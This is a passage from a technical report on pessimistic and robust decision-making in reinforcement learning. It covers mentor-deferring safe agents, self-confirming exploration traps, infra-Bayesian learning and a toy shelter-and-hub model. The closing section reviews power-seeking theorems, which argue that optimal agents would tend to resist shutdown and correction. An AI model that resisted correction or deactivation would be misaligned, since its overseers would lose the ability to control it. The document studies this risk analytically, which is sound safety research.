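where $z_\alpha$ is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, or −1.28 at α = 0.1. If the standard deviation is 5, the pessimist marks an action down by 0.06 after 10,000 trials and by 0.64 after 100. A new action that is slightly better than a familiar one can therefore look worse.

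### An agent that can ask for help

Cohen and Hutter (2020) use this tendency in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They wanted an agent to avoid disasters its designers had not thought to describe, so they tried to make it wary of anything new.

Their agent starts with a countable set of world-models. Each model gives the probability of the next observation and reward, and these probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent need never meet the same state twice. The agent gives every model a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. This gives a set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$, and the agent follows the policy

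$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted return of policy π in model ν, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a delivery robot has always used the road and has never tried a tunnel. It considers three models.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
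| The tunnel is clear | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The tunnel is slow | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The tunnel is flooded and would destroy the robot | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

At β = 0.9 the robot needs only the first two models, whose weights total 0.95. The tunnel is worth at least 0.6 in both, so the robot takes it. At β = 0.97 it must also include the third model, so it stays on the road. Driving on the road reveals nothing about the tunnel, so the weights don't change, and the robot, left to itself, would never use the tunnel.

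Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, which can be a human or a policy the designers already trust. At any step the agent can defer, letting the mentor choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it samples a world-model from its posterior and a model of the mentor's behaviour from a second posterior, then estimates how well the modelled mentor would do in the sampled world. The agent defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

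Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would use the tunnel, and draws its margin uniformly from between 0 and 2. Seven times in ten it draws the model with the clear tunnel, where the mentor's advantage is 0.4, and then defers with probability 0.2. When it draws the model with the slow tunnel, it defers with probability 0.05, so it defers on about 15% of deliveries overall. Once the mentor has driven through and found the tunnel clear, the robot rules out the other two models, values the tunnel at 0.9, and uses it without deferring again. But if the robot were sure that the mentor always used the road, it would expect no gain from deferring and would never learn about the tunnel.

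### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy in the true environment eventually falls short of the mentor's by no more than any chosen margin, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. A model keeps its weight only if it eventually predicts the results of the agent's actual actions correctly. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed amount, the agent would keep deferring and seeing the mentor's results, until even its most pessimistic model reflected those results in the value it assigned to the mentor's policy.

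The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. Let μ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of this model, then

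$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until E happens, μ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. Unlucky data can lower both weights, but the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. As long as the weight of $\mu_E$ stays above 1 − β, the agent has to include it when computing the worst case, because the other models' weights add up to less than β. Any plan that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

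The agent treats every unprecedented event as a possible disaster, including harmless ones. It can stop treating an event E this way after the mentor causes it, because Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive number. The reward that follows E therefore refutes $\mu_E$, the model that predicts zero reward after E. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's worst-case value is zero only finitely many times.

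The theorem also implies that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 0, provided a program can recognise such actions within the agent's computing limits. It further implies that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event does not help the agent achieve anything else, because everything that follows the event is worth zero in the worst case.

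Neither result requires the agent to stay in states with few successors. If a mentor drives all over a city, the agent may come to do the same. The agent's pessimism rules out new kinds of event, and how many options this leaves depends on what the mentor does.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends heavily on β. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, then β = 0.95 gives no guarantee, since the right-hand side is negative, and a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999. The designers have to choose β without knowing $w(\mu_E)$, because the method is meant to cover events they haven't thought of. For any fixed β, some events are so complicated, and their models so unlikely, that the bound guarantees nothing.

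Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action at first, which raises the weight on the true model before the agent acts alone. If this took the true model's weight from 0.01 to 0.5, the weight of $\mu_E$ would rise from 0.001 to 0.05, and β = 0.9995 would be enough for 99%. But if the weight of $\mu_E$ starts out small relative to the true model's, it can never become a large share of the total.

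The proofs also assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment, $\mu_E$, and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy. To make sure that $\mu_E$ is included, Cohen and Hutter use every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and the guarantee covers events that a program can detect within slightly tighter limits. Nobody could compute the posterior over so large a class. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation that is tractable only when the class is very simple.

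The results about the mentor are also asymptotic, so they put no limit on how long the agent may take to catch up. Cohen and Hutter point out that regret bounds are impossible in environments this general, because a single wrong action may permanently rule out every good outcome.

The safety theorem also does not rule out the mentor causing E. Cohen and Hutter treat the mentor as a demonstrator. They see a risk in relying on a mentor to supervise, because a person who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might still fail to recognise one as it develops.

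Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids a problem with ordinary robust MDPs. The methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui require an estimate of every transition. Cohen and Hutter object that a learner could obtain these estimates only by visiting the failure states that the robust policy is meant to avoid.

### A trap that confirms itself

A learner without a mentor has to explore by itself. Song and colleagues show how a fixed level of pessimism can stop it from ever doing so. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of c and leaves the agent in the same state. An exploratory action gives a reward of 0 and reveals whether the dynamics are good or bad, because it leads to a different state in each case. From either state, the agent can collect c at every step, or make an attempt that gives 0 at first and then, at every later step, 1 if the dynamics are good or 0 if they are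 bad.

If the dynamics are good, exploring and then making the attempt is worth γ²/(1 − γ), because the rewards start two steps later. The safe action is worth c/(1 − γ), so exploring is better whenever c < γ², which is 0.81 for γ = 0.9. For c = 0.5, the returns are as follows.

| Plan | Good dynamics | Bad dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe action forever | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Explore, then choose accordingly | 8.1 | 4.5 |

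Suppose the agent gives the good dynamics a probability of 0.8 and uses a quantile of 0.2 or lower. The outcome at that quantile is the bad one, so the agent values the attempt at zero. It expects to return to collecting c after exploring, which makes exploring worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and it takes the safe action. It learns nothing from this, so it has the same beliefs at the next step and makes the same choice. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. If the dynamics are in fact good, the value of the agent's policy is 3.1 below the optimum at every step, and the total shortfall grows linearly with time.

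The agent in this example plans as if its beliefs would never change, but allowing for what it would learn would not free it, just as it did not persuade the worst-case shopkeeper to run her trial. At a quantile of 0.25, on the other hand, it would count on the good outcome and explore at once. (A Bayes-adaptive planner would explore at any probability of good dynamics above 14%.)

Song and colleagues pair this with an example in which the same caution helps. The agent can again collect 0.5 at every step, or it can take an irreversible risky action that gives 0 at first, then 1 at every later step if the dynamics are good or −1 if they are bad. If the probability of good dynamics is 0.8, the risky action yields a total of 5.4 on average, so a planner that maximizes the average takes it. If the dynamics turn out to be bad, it ends up with 14 less than if it had stayed safe. A pessimistic planner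 stays safe and gives up only 4 if the dynamics are good. The agent has the same beliefs in both examples, but the examples differ in whether it can learn which dynamics are true before committing itself.

Their remedy is to change the quantile over time. In the kth stage of learning, the agent uses

$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\Big\{\, 1 - \delta \, r_k(s,a)\, \frac{\ln 2k}{\sqrt{k}},\;\; \underline{\alpha} \Big\}$$

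for action a in state s. Here $r_k$ is the number of times the agent has tried that pair divided by the average over all pairs, δ sets how much early caution it has, and $\underline{\alpha}$ is the lowest quantile allowed. With δ = 1, an action tried an average number of times has a quantile of 0.47 at stage 100, while an action tried a tenth as often has a quantile of 0.95. The agent has become an optimist about exactly the actions that a fixed pessimist would avoid. Song and colleagues prove that its expected total shortfall then grows only with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors.

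They tested this on RiverSwim, a chain of states with a tiny reward at the starting end and a large one at the far end. With six states, an agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start and earned almost nothing. With ten, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed there. The 0.5 agent was roughly neutral, so pessimism can't be the only cause. An agent that places no value on gaining information may also fail to explore a long path. The agent with the changing quantile reached the far end and did better than posterior sampling, a standard method that draws one model from the posterior and acts on it.

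In a second test, on a small grid with a shortcut that usually led into a hole, all the quantile agents lost less than posterior sampling. A quantile of 0.3 was generally better than 0.5, but 0.1 could be worse than 0.3, so more pessimism didn't always help, even where exploring was risky.

### Learning which guarantee holds

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian learning to try to keep the worst-case rule without giving up exploration. The agent has several hypotheses, each of which leaves part of the world's behaviour unspecified. It plans for the worst case within each hypothesis but uses data to find out which hypotheses hold.

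*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines an imprecise belief as a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions and applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule to this set. A hypothesis M assigns an imprecise belief M(a) to each action a. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution of outcomes lies in M(a) whenever the agent takes a, whatever has happened before. Within that limit, the distribution may change arbitrarily over time and may depend on the agent's past actions.

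For example, a commuter wants to arrive on time and can take either of two buses. One hypothesis says only that the first bus is on time with a probability of at least 0.7 every day, and the other says only that the second bus is on time with a probability of at least 0.6. If the commuter put everything that either hypothesis allows into one uncertainty set, each bus would be late every day in its worst case, and she would have no reason to prefer either. An infra-Bayesian commuter can try the first bus and, if it is late much more than 30% of the time, reject the first hypothesis and switch to the second bus.

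Regret here is the shortfall from what a true hypothesis guarantees. Over T rounds it is

$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \Big( T \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \Big)$$

where θ is the environment's actual behaviour and r is the reward. If the first hypothesis is true, the commuter's benchmark is 0.7, and if only the second is true, it is 0.6. If both are true, low regret against each of them requires her to earn about 0.7. If neither is true, she has no guarantee.

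The benchmark limits how far the agent has to explore. Suppose the second bus is in fact always on time. A commuter who takes the first one and arrives on time 70% of the time has no regret, because none of her hypotheses guarantees anything better. In a version of the trap where the agent starts over each episode, it would have to explore if the good dynamics were a separate hypothesis, because that hypothesis guarantees more than the safe action yields. It would not have to if a single hypothesis covered both the good and the bad dynamics.

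To learn which hypotheses are true, Appel and Kosoy use something like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits reliably if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. They set the odds so that total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore win forever, so the predictions must come to agree with any true hypothesis.

However, a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. If an action is guaranteed to earn at least 0.7 and always earns 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 does not violate the guarantee. An additional bettor therefore profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. The agent then chooses actions that either earn close to the benchmark or help distinguish between the hypotheses.

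For robust MDPs played in T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, and with a limit on the total reward per episode, the regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A T}\big)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. Under that bound, cutting the average shortfall per episode to a tenth could take a thousand times as many episodes, compared with a hundred times under the new one. Unlike most of the methods in the section on learning from data, this one needs no simulator and no ball around a nominal model. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match the bound.

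The guarantee is also weak where one mistake can do permanent damage. A hypothesis must hold whatever has happened before, so if a mistake in one episode could ruin all later ones, a true hypothesis would have to allow for that ruin and could guarantee very little. Cohen and Hutter's mentor is meant for such cases.

### A first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution μ, scaled by a weight λ, and a constant b. For a plan with return f, the agent calculates $\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$ for each pair and uses the lowest result as the plan's value. After each observation, it adds to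 b the value of the possibilities that the observation ruled out, which keeps later choices consistent with the original plan. With only one pair, the agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four tests.

Most of the tests were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. In one, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it at least a 0.4 probability of a payout. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. This is a weak comparison because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second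 arm.

Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing 1 dollar. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It followed the best policy, taking only the opaque box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below.

The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, and planned for the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

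| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds it did far worse. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If the runs were set up this way, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in a typical safe run. Even if the Bayesian agent had the maximum regret of 960 in every risky run, its average regret would have been only about 10, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

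This is the self-confirming trap again. The agent learned which arm gave rewards more often, then avoided that arm because it might be the one with the trap. The agent could have found out that the world was safe only by pulling that arm, and even 100 pulls would not have been enough to be confident, because a trap with a 1% chance of triggering on each pull would not trigger in 100 pulls more than a third of the time. The designers had the agent plan for the worst case across safe and risky worlds, when they could have had it treat the two as hypotheses to test.

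Aryal and colleagues note that the agent handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time. In a stateless problem, the agent's actions don't affect the situation it faces next, so the tests can show it avoiding an unfamiliar action but not staying in a familiar state.

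## What the adversary may do, and what the agent sees first

In the last three sections, a commuter who fears floods moves to the village with three bridges, an investor who doubts her forecast buys early instead of waiting, and a pessimistic robot never tries the tunnel. A small model can reproduce all three of these seemingly conflicting choices with the same worst-case rule, by changing only what may go wrong and what the agent knows when she acts. The model and its figures are this report's own, not a published result.

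### A shelter and a hub

A hiker can stop at a shelter, which is worth c for certain, or walk on to a hub with k exits. An open exit leads to a goal worth 1, and a closed exit gives 0. She can try only one exit, she can't walk back to the shelter, and there is no discounting. If she were sure every exit was open, the hub would be worth 1 to her for any k.

The table gives the hub's value under five assumptions. The example has four exits (k = 4), a closure probability q of 0.3, a limit G of one closure, a lowest success probability l of 0.5, and a shelter worth 0.6.

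| What may go wrong | What she knows when she picks an exit | Value of the hub | In the example | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each exit closes independently with probability q | Which exits are open | 1 − qᵏ | 0.99 | Hub |
| An adversary may close every exit | Which exits are open | 0 | 0 | Shelter |
| An adversary may close at most G exits | Which exits are open | 1 if k > G, otherwise 0 | 1 | Hub |
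| An adversary may close at most G exits before she draws one at random | Only the limit G | 1 − G/k, for k ≥ G | 0.75 | Hub |
| An adversary may lower each exit's chance of success to l | Only the floor l | l | 0.5 | Shelter |

If closures are independent and she gets a warning, she fails only if all the exits are closed, which has probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. This is ordinary risk, and a planner who knew q and averaged over outcomes would get the same probability. It is also the worst-case probability for a planner who knows only that closures are independent and that each has probability at most q.

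If the adversary may close every exit from the hub, it does, and the agent learns of the closures too late to avoid them. If it may close at most G of the k exits and the agent can see which are closed before she chooses, it can stop her only by closing all k. The hub's value is therefore 0 when k ≤ G and 1 when k > G.

Suppose the agent must choose an exit without seeing which ones are closed, and she takes exit i with probability $x_i$. The adversary closes the G exits she is most likely to take. Their probabilities add up to at least G/k, because the largest G of k numbers average at least as much as all k. She can hold the sum to G/k by making every exit equally likely, so she succeeds with probability 1 − G/k. To beat a shelter worth 0.6, the hub needs more than 2.5 exits per closure, which means at least three exits against one closure and six against two.

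In the last row, whichever exit she takes, the adversary lowers it to l, so mixing several exits still gives her an average of l.

### Two different comparisons

She may have reason to go to the hub even when more exits would not help her. A fifth exit would raise the hub's value by 0.05 if she chose blind against one closure, and by only 0.006 if closures were independent and she had a warning. It would add nothing in the other three cases. If the floor l were 0.7 instead of 0.5, she would go to the hub even if it had only one exit.

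Much of the apparent conflict comes from mixing up two comparisons. When the alternative is a guaranteed shelter, doubts about the exits can only lower the hub's value below 1, so they can only favour the shelter. But when she compares two hubs, the same doubts can make her prefer the one with more exits. Suppose one hub has a single exit worth 1 and another has four exits worth 0.9 each. An ordinary planner who thinks every exit is open takes the first. If an adversary may close one exit and she will see which before choosing an exit, the first hub is worth 0 and the second 0.9, so she takes the second.

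The commuter's two villages are like these two hubs, because a flood can hit either village. The second village has three bridges, and the flood can close one of them. If she is warned before she leaves, a day there is worth 8. Without a warning, she can pick a bridge at random and expect 5.3, which is better than the 0 she would get in the first village. If she could also work from home for 6 a day, she would choose the second village when warned and stay at home otherwise. If the flood could close all three bridges, a day in either village would be worth 0 in the worst case.

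### Who moves last

The limit on closures doesn't determine the hub's value by itself. Write $o_i = 1$ if exit i is open and $o_i = 0$ if it is closed, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of all patterns with at most G closures, where G is at least 1 and less than k. The same set gives three different values:

$$\min_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \max_i \, o_i = 1, \qquad \max_x \min_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \sum_i x_i o_i = 1 - \frac{G}{k}, \qquad \max_i \min_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \, o_i = 0$$

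On the left, the adversary closes exits, and the hiker sees which are open before she picks one. In the middle, she sets the probability of picking each exit, and the adversary closes exits before she draws one. On the right, the adversary waits until she has picked an exit and then closes it. With four exits and one closure, the hub is worth 1, 0.75 and 0 respectively, so she prefers a shelter worth 0.6 only if the adversary can react to the exit she picked.

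The agent needs to hide only the result of her draw, not the probabilities she draws with. An adversary that didn't know the probabilities could still close G of the k exits at random, which would leave each exit open with probability 1 − G/k.

The last two values correspond to the two kinds of rectangular set. The exits are the actions available at the hub, and an s-rectangular set can require their closure probabilities to add up to at most G. The smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it does not have this limit. Since the adversary could close any one exit under the s-rectangular set, it can close all of them under the larger set, and the hub's value falls to 0.

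A limit that covers several states can help her more, but only if the adversary acts before it knows where she is. Suppose a coin toss sends her to one of two hubs with four exits each, and the adversary may close one exit in total. If it sees the result of the toss first, she succeeds with probability 0.75. If it acts before the toss, it picks the wrong hub half the time, and her probability of success rises to 0.875. The courier's adversaries differed in the same way.

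A warning helps only if the adversary can't act again afterwards. If it can wait to close an exit until the agent has started down it, the agent may see four open exits and still get nothing. A morning traffic report helps a driver avoid roadworks, but not an accident that blocks the road after she has left.

### Putting the closures into the state

A modeller can write the hub with a warning using an sa-rectangular set by including the closures in the next state, even though the problem can look coupled because closing one exit uses up the budget for the others. With four exits and at most one closure, the hub has five versions: one with every exit open, and four with one exit closed. The action "go to the hub" leads to one of these versions, and the adversary chooses which. Inside each version, every exit has a known result.

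Only one state-action pair now has uncertain dynamics, so the adversary has no choices to link across pairs. Every version of the hub has an open exit, so the robust Bellman equation gives the hub a value of 1. If the hiker must instead choose an exit without knowing which are open, and the adversary may close any exit after seeing her choice, the uncertainty set is also sa-rectangular, but the hub is worth 0. So rectangularity alone doesn't determine whether a robust planner keeps many routes open.

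Listing every version can take a lot of computation. With 20 exits and up to 10 closures, there are 616,666 versions. If the exits are interchangeable, she only needs to know how many are closed and where one open exit is, so 11 versions are enough.

Including the number of remaining departures in the state served the same purpose for sets that limit the number of departures. Grand-Clément also adds states for factor models in which rewards don't depend on the next state, one for each factor. An action first leads to a factor, with known probabilities, and the adversary then chooses where that factor leads.

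The rewriting changes the hiker's problem unless she sees the closures. A policy for the enlarged problem can choose a different exit in each version of the hub, and a hiker who couldn't tell the versions apart couldn't follow it. This is not an obstacle in the factor model, because the planner makes no choice in the added states.

### Storms, and exits that fail together

The formula 1 − qᵏ assumes that the exits close independently. If instead a single storm closes all of them at once with probability 0.3, the hub is worth 0.7 however many exits it has. This is also her worst case if she knows each exit's closure probability but not how the closures depend on one another. She would still prefer the hub to a shelter worth 0.6, but not to one worth 0.8.

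A weaker common cause can matter almost as much. If a storm closes everything with probability 0.1, and independent rockfalls bring each exit's total closure probability up to 0.3, the hub with four exits is worth 0.898. Adding more exits cannot raise its value above 0.9.

This matters only because she can react to closures. If she had to choose an exit without seeing which were closed, she would succeed with probability 0.7 in every version, since only the exit she takes affects her result. Grand-Clément proves a general form of this result for distributionally robust MDPs, in which an adversary chooses a probability distribution over dynamics and a fresh draw from it determines what happens at each step. If the planner doesn't see the draws, her expected return depends only on the average dynamics. So to value her options correctly, a planner needs to know whether closures share a cause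 only if she can respond to them.

### A second try and a second visit

A second attempt can make up for the lack of a warning. Suppose two of the four exits are closed and she doesn't know which. With one attempt, she succeeds half the time and should take the shelter. With two attempts, she fails only if both exits she tries are closed, which has probability 1/6, so the hub is worth 0.83 and she should go there.

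A second attempt can also raise the hub's value in the problem with a floor of 0.5. The value rises to 0.75 if the second exit works at least half the time regardless of what happened at the first, but stays at 0.5 if both exits fail for the same reason.

Repeated visits help if the closures last. Suppose she visits the hub ten times and the adversary may close three of the four exits. If the closures are permanent, she tries new exits until she finds the open one and then keeps using it. She loses an average of 1.5 visits before finding it, so the hub is worth 8.5 in total, compared with 6 for ten stays at the shelter. If the adversary can choose three new exits before every visit, she learns nothing useful and the hub is worth only 2.5. The courier's records helped her for the same reason, because λ never changed.

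### Exits with different floors

Extra exits can be valuable even when the adversary sets each exit's success probability separately and she has only one attempt. The hub is worth as much as its highest floor, so adding an exit with a floor of 0.7 to four exits with floors of 0.5 raises its value to 0.7, which is better than the shelter. More exits also give more chances of finding a good one. If floors were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and she learned them before choosing, a single exit would beat a shelter worth 0.6 in 40% of cases, and the best of four would beat it in 87%.

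But when the floors come from data, the same rule can favour a single familiar route. Suppose ten hikers have tried each of the four exits, and eight succeeded at each. A rough 95% lower limit on each exit's success rate is 0.59, so she takes the shelter. If all forty hikers had used the same exit with the same success rate, its lower limit would be about 0.70, and she would go to the hub for that one exit. Cohen and Hutter's agent behaves similarly. Until a mentor has used a new kind of route, the agent may give it a floor of zero, and then such routes would not attract it, however many there were.

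If the hiker could walk back to the shelter, the hub would have another exit worth at least 0.6. The hub would then be worth at least as much as the shelter under all five assumptions, so part of the shelter's appeal comes from the rule that the hiker can't return to it.

### When the shelter may fail too

So far the shelter's outcome has been certain, which gives it an advantage. With a floor of 0.5 at every exit, the hiker switches to the hub once the shelter may fail more than one time in six, because the shelter's worst-case value is then below 0.5. The machine operator went back to running the machine hard for the same reason, once running it gently could also break it.

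A limit on closures can reverse her choice more sharply. If the adversary may close either one exit or the shelter, but not both, the shelter alone guarantees nothing. The hub guarantees 0.75 if she gets no warning and 1 if she does. If the adversary may close the shelter and every exit, all her plans are worth 0 in the worst case, so the worst-case rule gives her no reason to choose one over another.

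### Matching the model to the earlier results

Agents that kept many routes open could usually respond to a closure, or at least make their choice hard to predict. Eysenbach and Levine's robot arm resembled the hiker who draws an exit at random, because it varied its path without having trained with the blocks. The comparison is inexact because they put the blocks on the direct path rather than where blocks would most hurt the varied policy.

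Massiani and colleagues' pendulum and hopper are closer to the hub with independent closures and a warning. Random noise disturbs each action, but the controller sees the new state before it acts again. They also describe the preferred states as ones where "adversarial action noise takes longer" to push the agent towards its constraints. On this reading, the adversary has a limited budget of disturbances, so a pendulum that falls only after five bad pushes in a row would survive an adversary limited to four. Their tests used random noise, so the results support this reading only indirectly.

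Even planning for ordinary risk can keep an agent away from danger. Massiani and colleagues cite a textbook example in which two learners, neither of which assumes an adversary, walk near a cliff and sometimes take a random step. The learner that accounts for these random steps stays away from the edge, while the other learns the shortest path, which runs right beside the edge.

The investor who buys early chooses between a safe payoff today and the chance of another rise, which has a low worst-case payoff. For the firm that delays building a factory, waiting is closer to the safe option.

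### An experiment that would tell them apart

An experimenter could raise the shelter's reward until an agent stops going to the hub, then repeat with different numbers of exits. The reward at which the agent switches shows how much the hub is worth to it. The table gives the predicted switching points for the figures used above. The last row is for an entropy-regularised agent with a temperature of 0.2 that trained with every exit open.

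| Agent's assumption or objective | 1 exit | 2 exits | 3 exits | 4 exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every exit is always open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent closures, with a warning | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| At most one closure, with a warning | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At most one closure, no warning | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Separate floors of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
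| Any number of closures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward plus entropy | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.28 |

The last row adds the entropy bonus of α ln k for k equally good exits, where α is the temperature. This agent would turn down a guaranteed reward of 1.2 to go to a hub with four exits, none of which leads to more than 1. A worst-case planner would never do this, because an adversary can only lower the hub's value. The test could therefore distinguish an agent that protects itself against closures from one that gets a bonus for having choices.

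The experimenter should also route several exits through one corridor. A planner that guards against the corridor closing would count them as a single exit, while the entropy-regularised agent would still count each one. Removing the warning, allowing a second attempt and letting the shelter fail would each test one of the other assumptions. A learner trained with random closures might match the second row without being robust, so the comparison should include an ordinary learner trained on the same data.

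A similar change to the pendulum test would help check the idea of a budget. The experimenter could replace the random noise with an adversary that pushes the pendulum in the worst direction a fixed number of times, then count how many pushes each policy survives. A pendulum closer to upright probably has both more safe actions and more time before it falls. Disabling some of the safe actions without moving the pendulum would show whether the extra actions or the extra time protects it.

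## What this implies for power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about agents whose goals are unknown, unlike the hiker at the fork, who knew what each exit was worth to her. These theorems are a leading formal argument for the claim that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. Under a worst-case rule, the tendency they describe can persist, grow stronger or reverse, depending on which of the agent's options are uncertain.

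### POWER and permuted rewards

Turner and colleagues measure how powerful a state is by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\, V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \,\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of the best policy from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment, which depends on an arbitrary look-ahead length and ignores the discount rate.

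Suppose the reward of each state is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2. A hub that leads to k rooms where the agent can stay forever has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the average value of the highest of the k rooms' rewards. That is 2/3 for two rooms and 4/5 for four.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards, so Turner and colleagues add a counting argument that works for any reward function. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a hub with two rooms, and the three places are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The hub is better in four of the six possible orders, those where the 10 is in one of the rooms, and switching off is better in the other two.

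In general, suppose that action a opens up a relabelled copy of every future that action a′ opens up, and perhaps more, and that the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. A future here means the discounted number of times the agent visits each state. If a′ is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes action a strictly better, because a is now worth at least what a′ was worth before, and a′ is worth no more than a was. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many of the permuted reward functions favour a as favour a′.

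*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a stronger version. If the larger side contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many permutations favour the larger side as favour the smaller. A hub with four rooms contains four copies of the switched-off state, so the ratio is at least four to one.

For agents that maximise long-run average reward, all that matters is which states or cycles they can end up in, so the conditions hold in many more environments. Because being switched off leaves an agent only one possible ending, Turner and colleagues infer that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them", if they physically could. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further, arguing that most goals conflict with human ones and that an intelligent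 agent would therefore "very probably resist correction".

An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER gives access to an extra destination, but going through it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the others.

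Turner and colleagues vary the rewards but keep the dynamics the same. They note that irregular randomness in the dynamics can already make the matching copies hard to find. They don't consider an agent that plans for the worst of several possible dynamics.

### The argument under a worst-case rule

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimal planning. It also holds for agents that choose an outcome at random, minimise their utility, accept anything above a threshold, or pick the best of a few random options. But they treat each option as a single lottery over outcomes. A robust planner's plan corresponds to a set of lotteries, one for each member of the uncertainty set, and none of their rules takes a minimum over such a set. The extension below is this report's derivation, not a published result.

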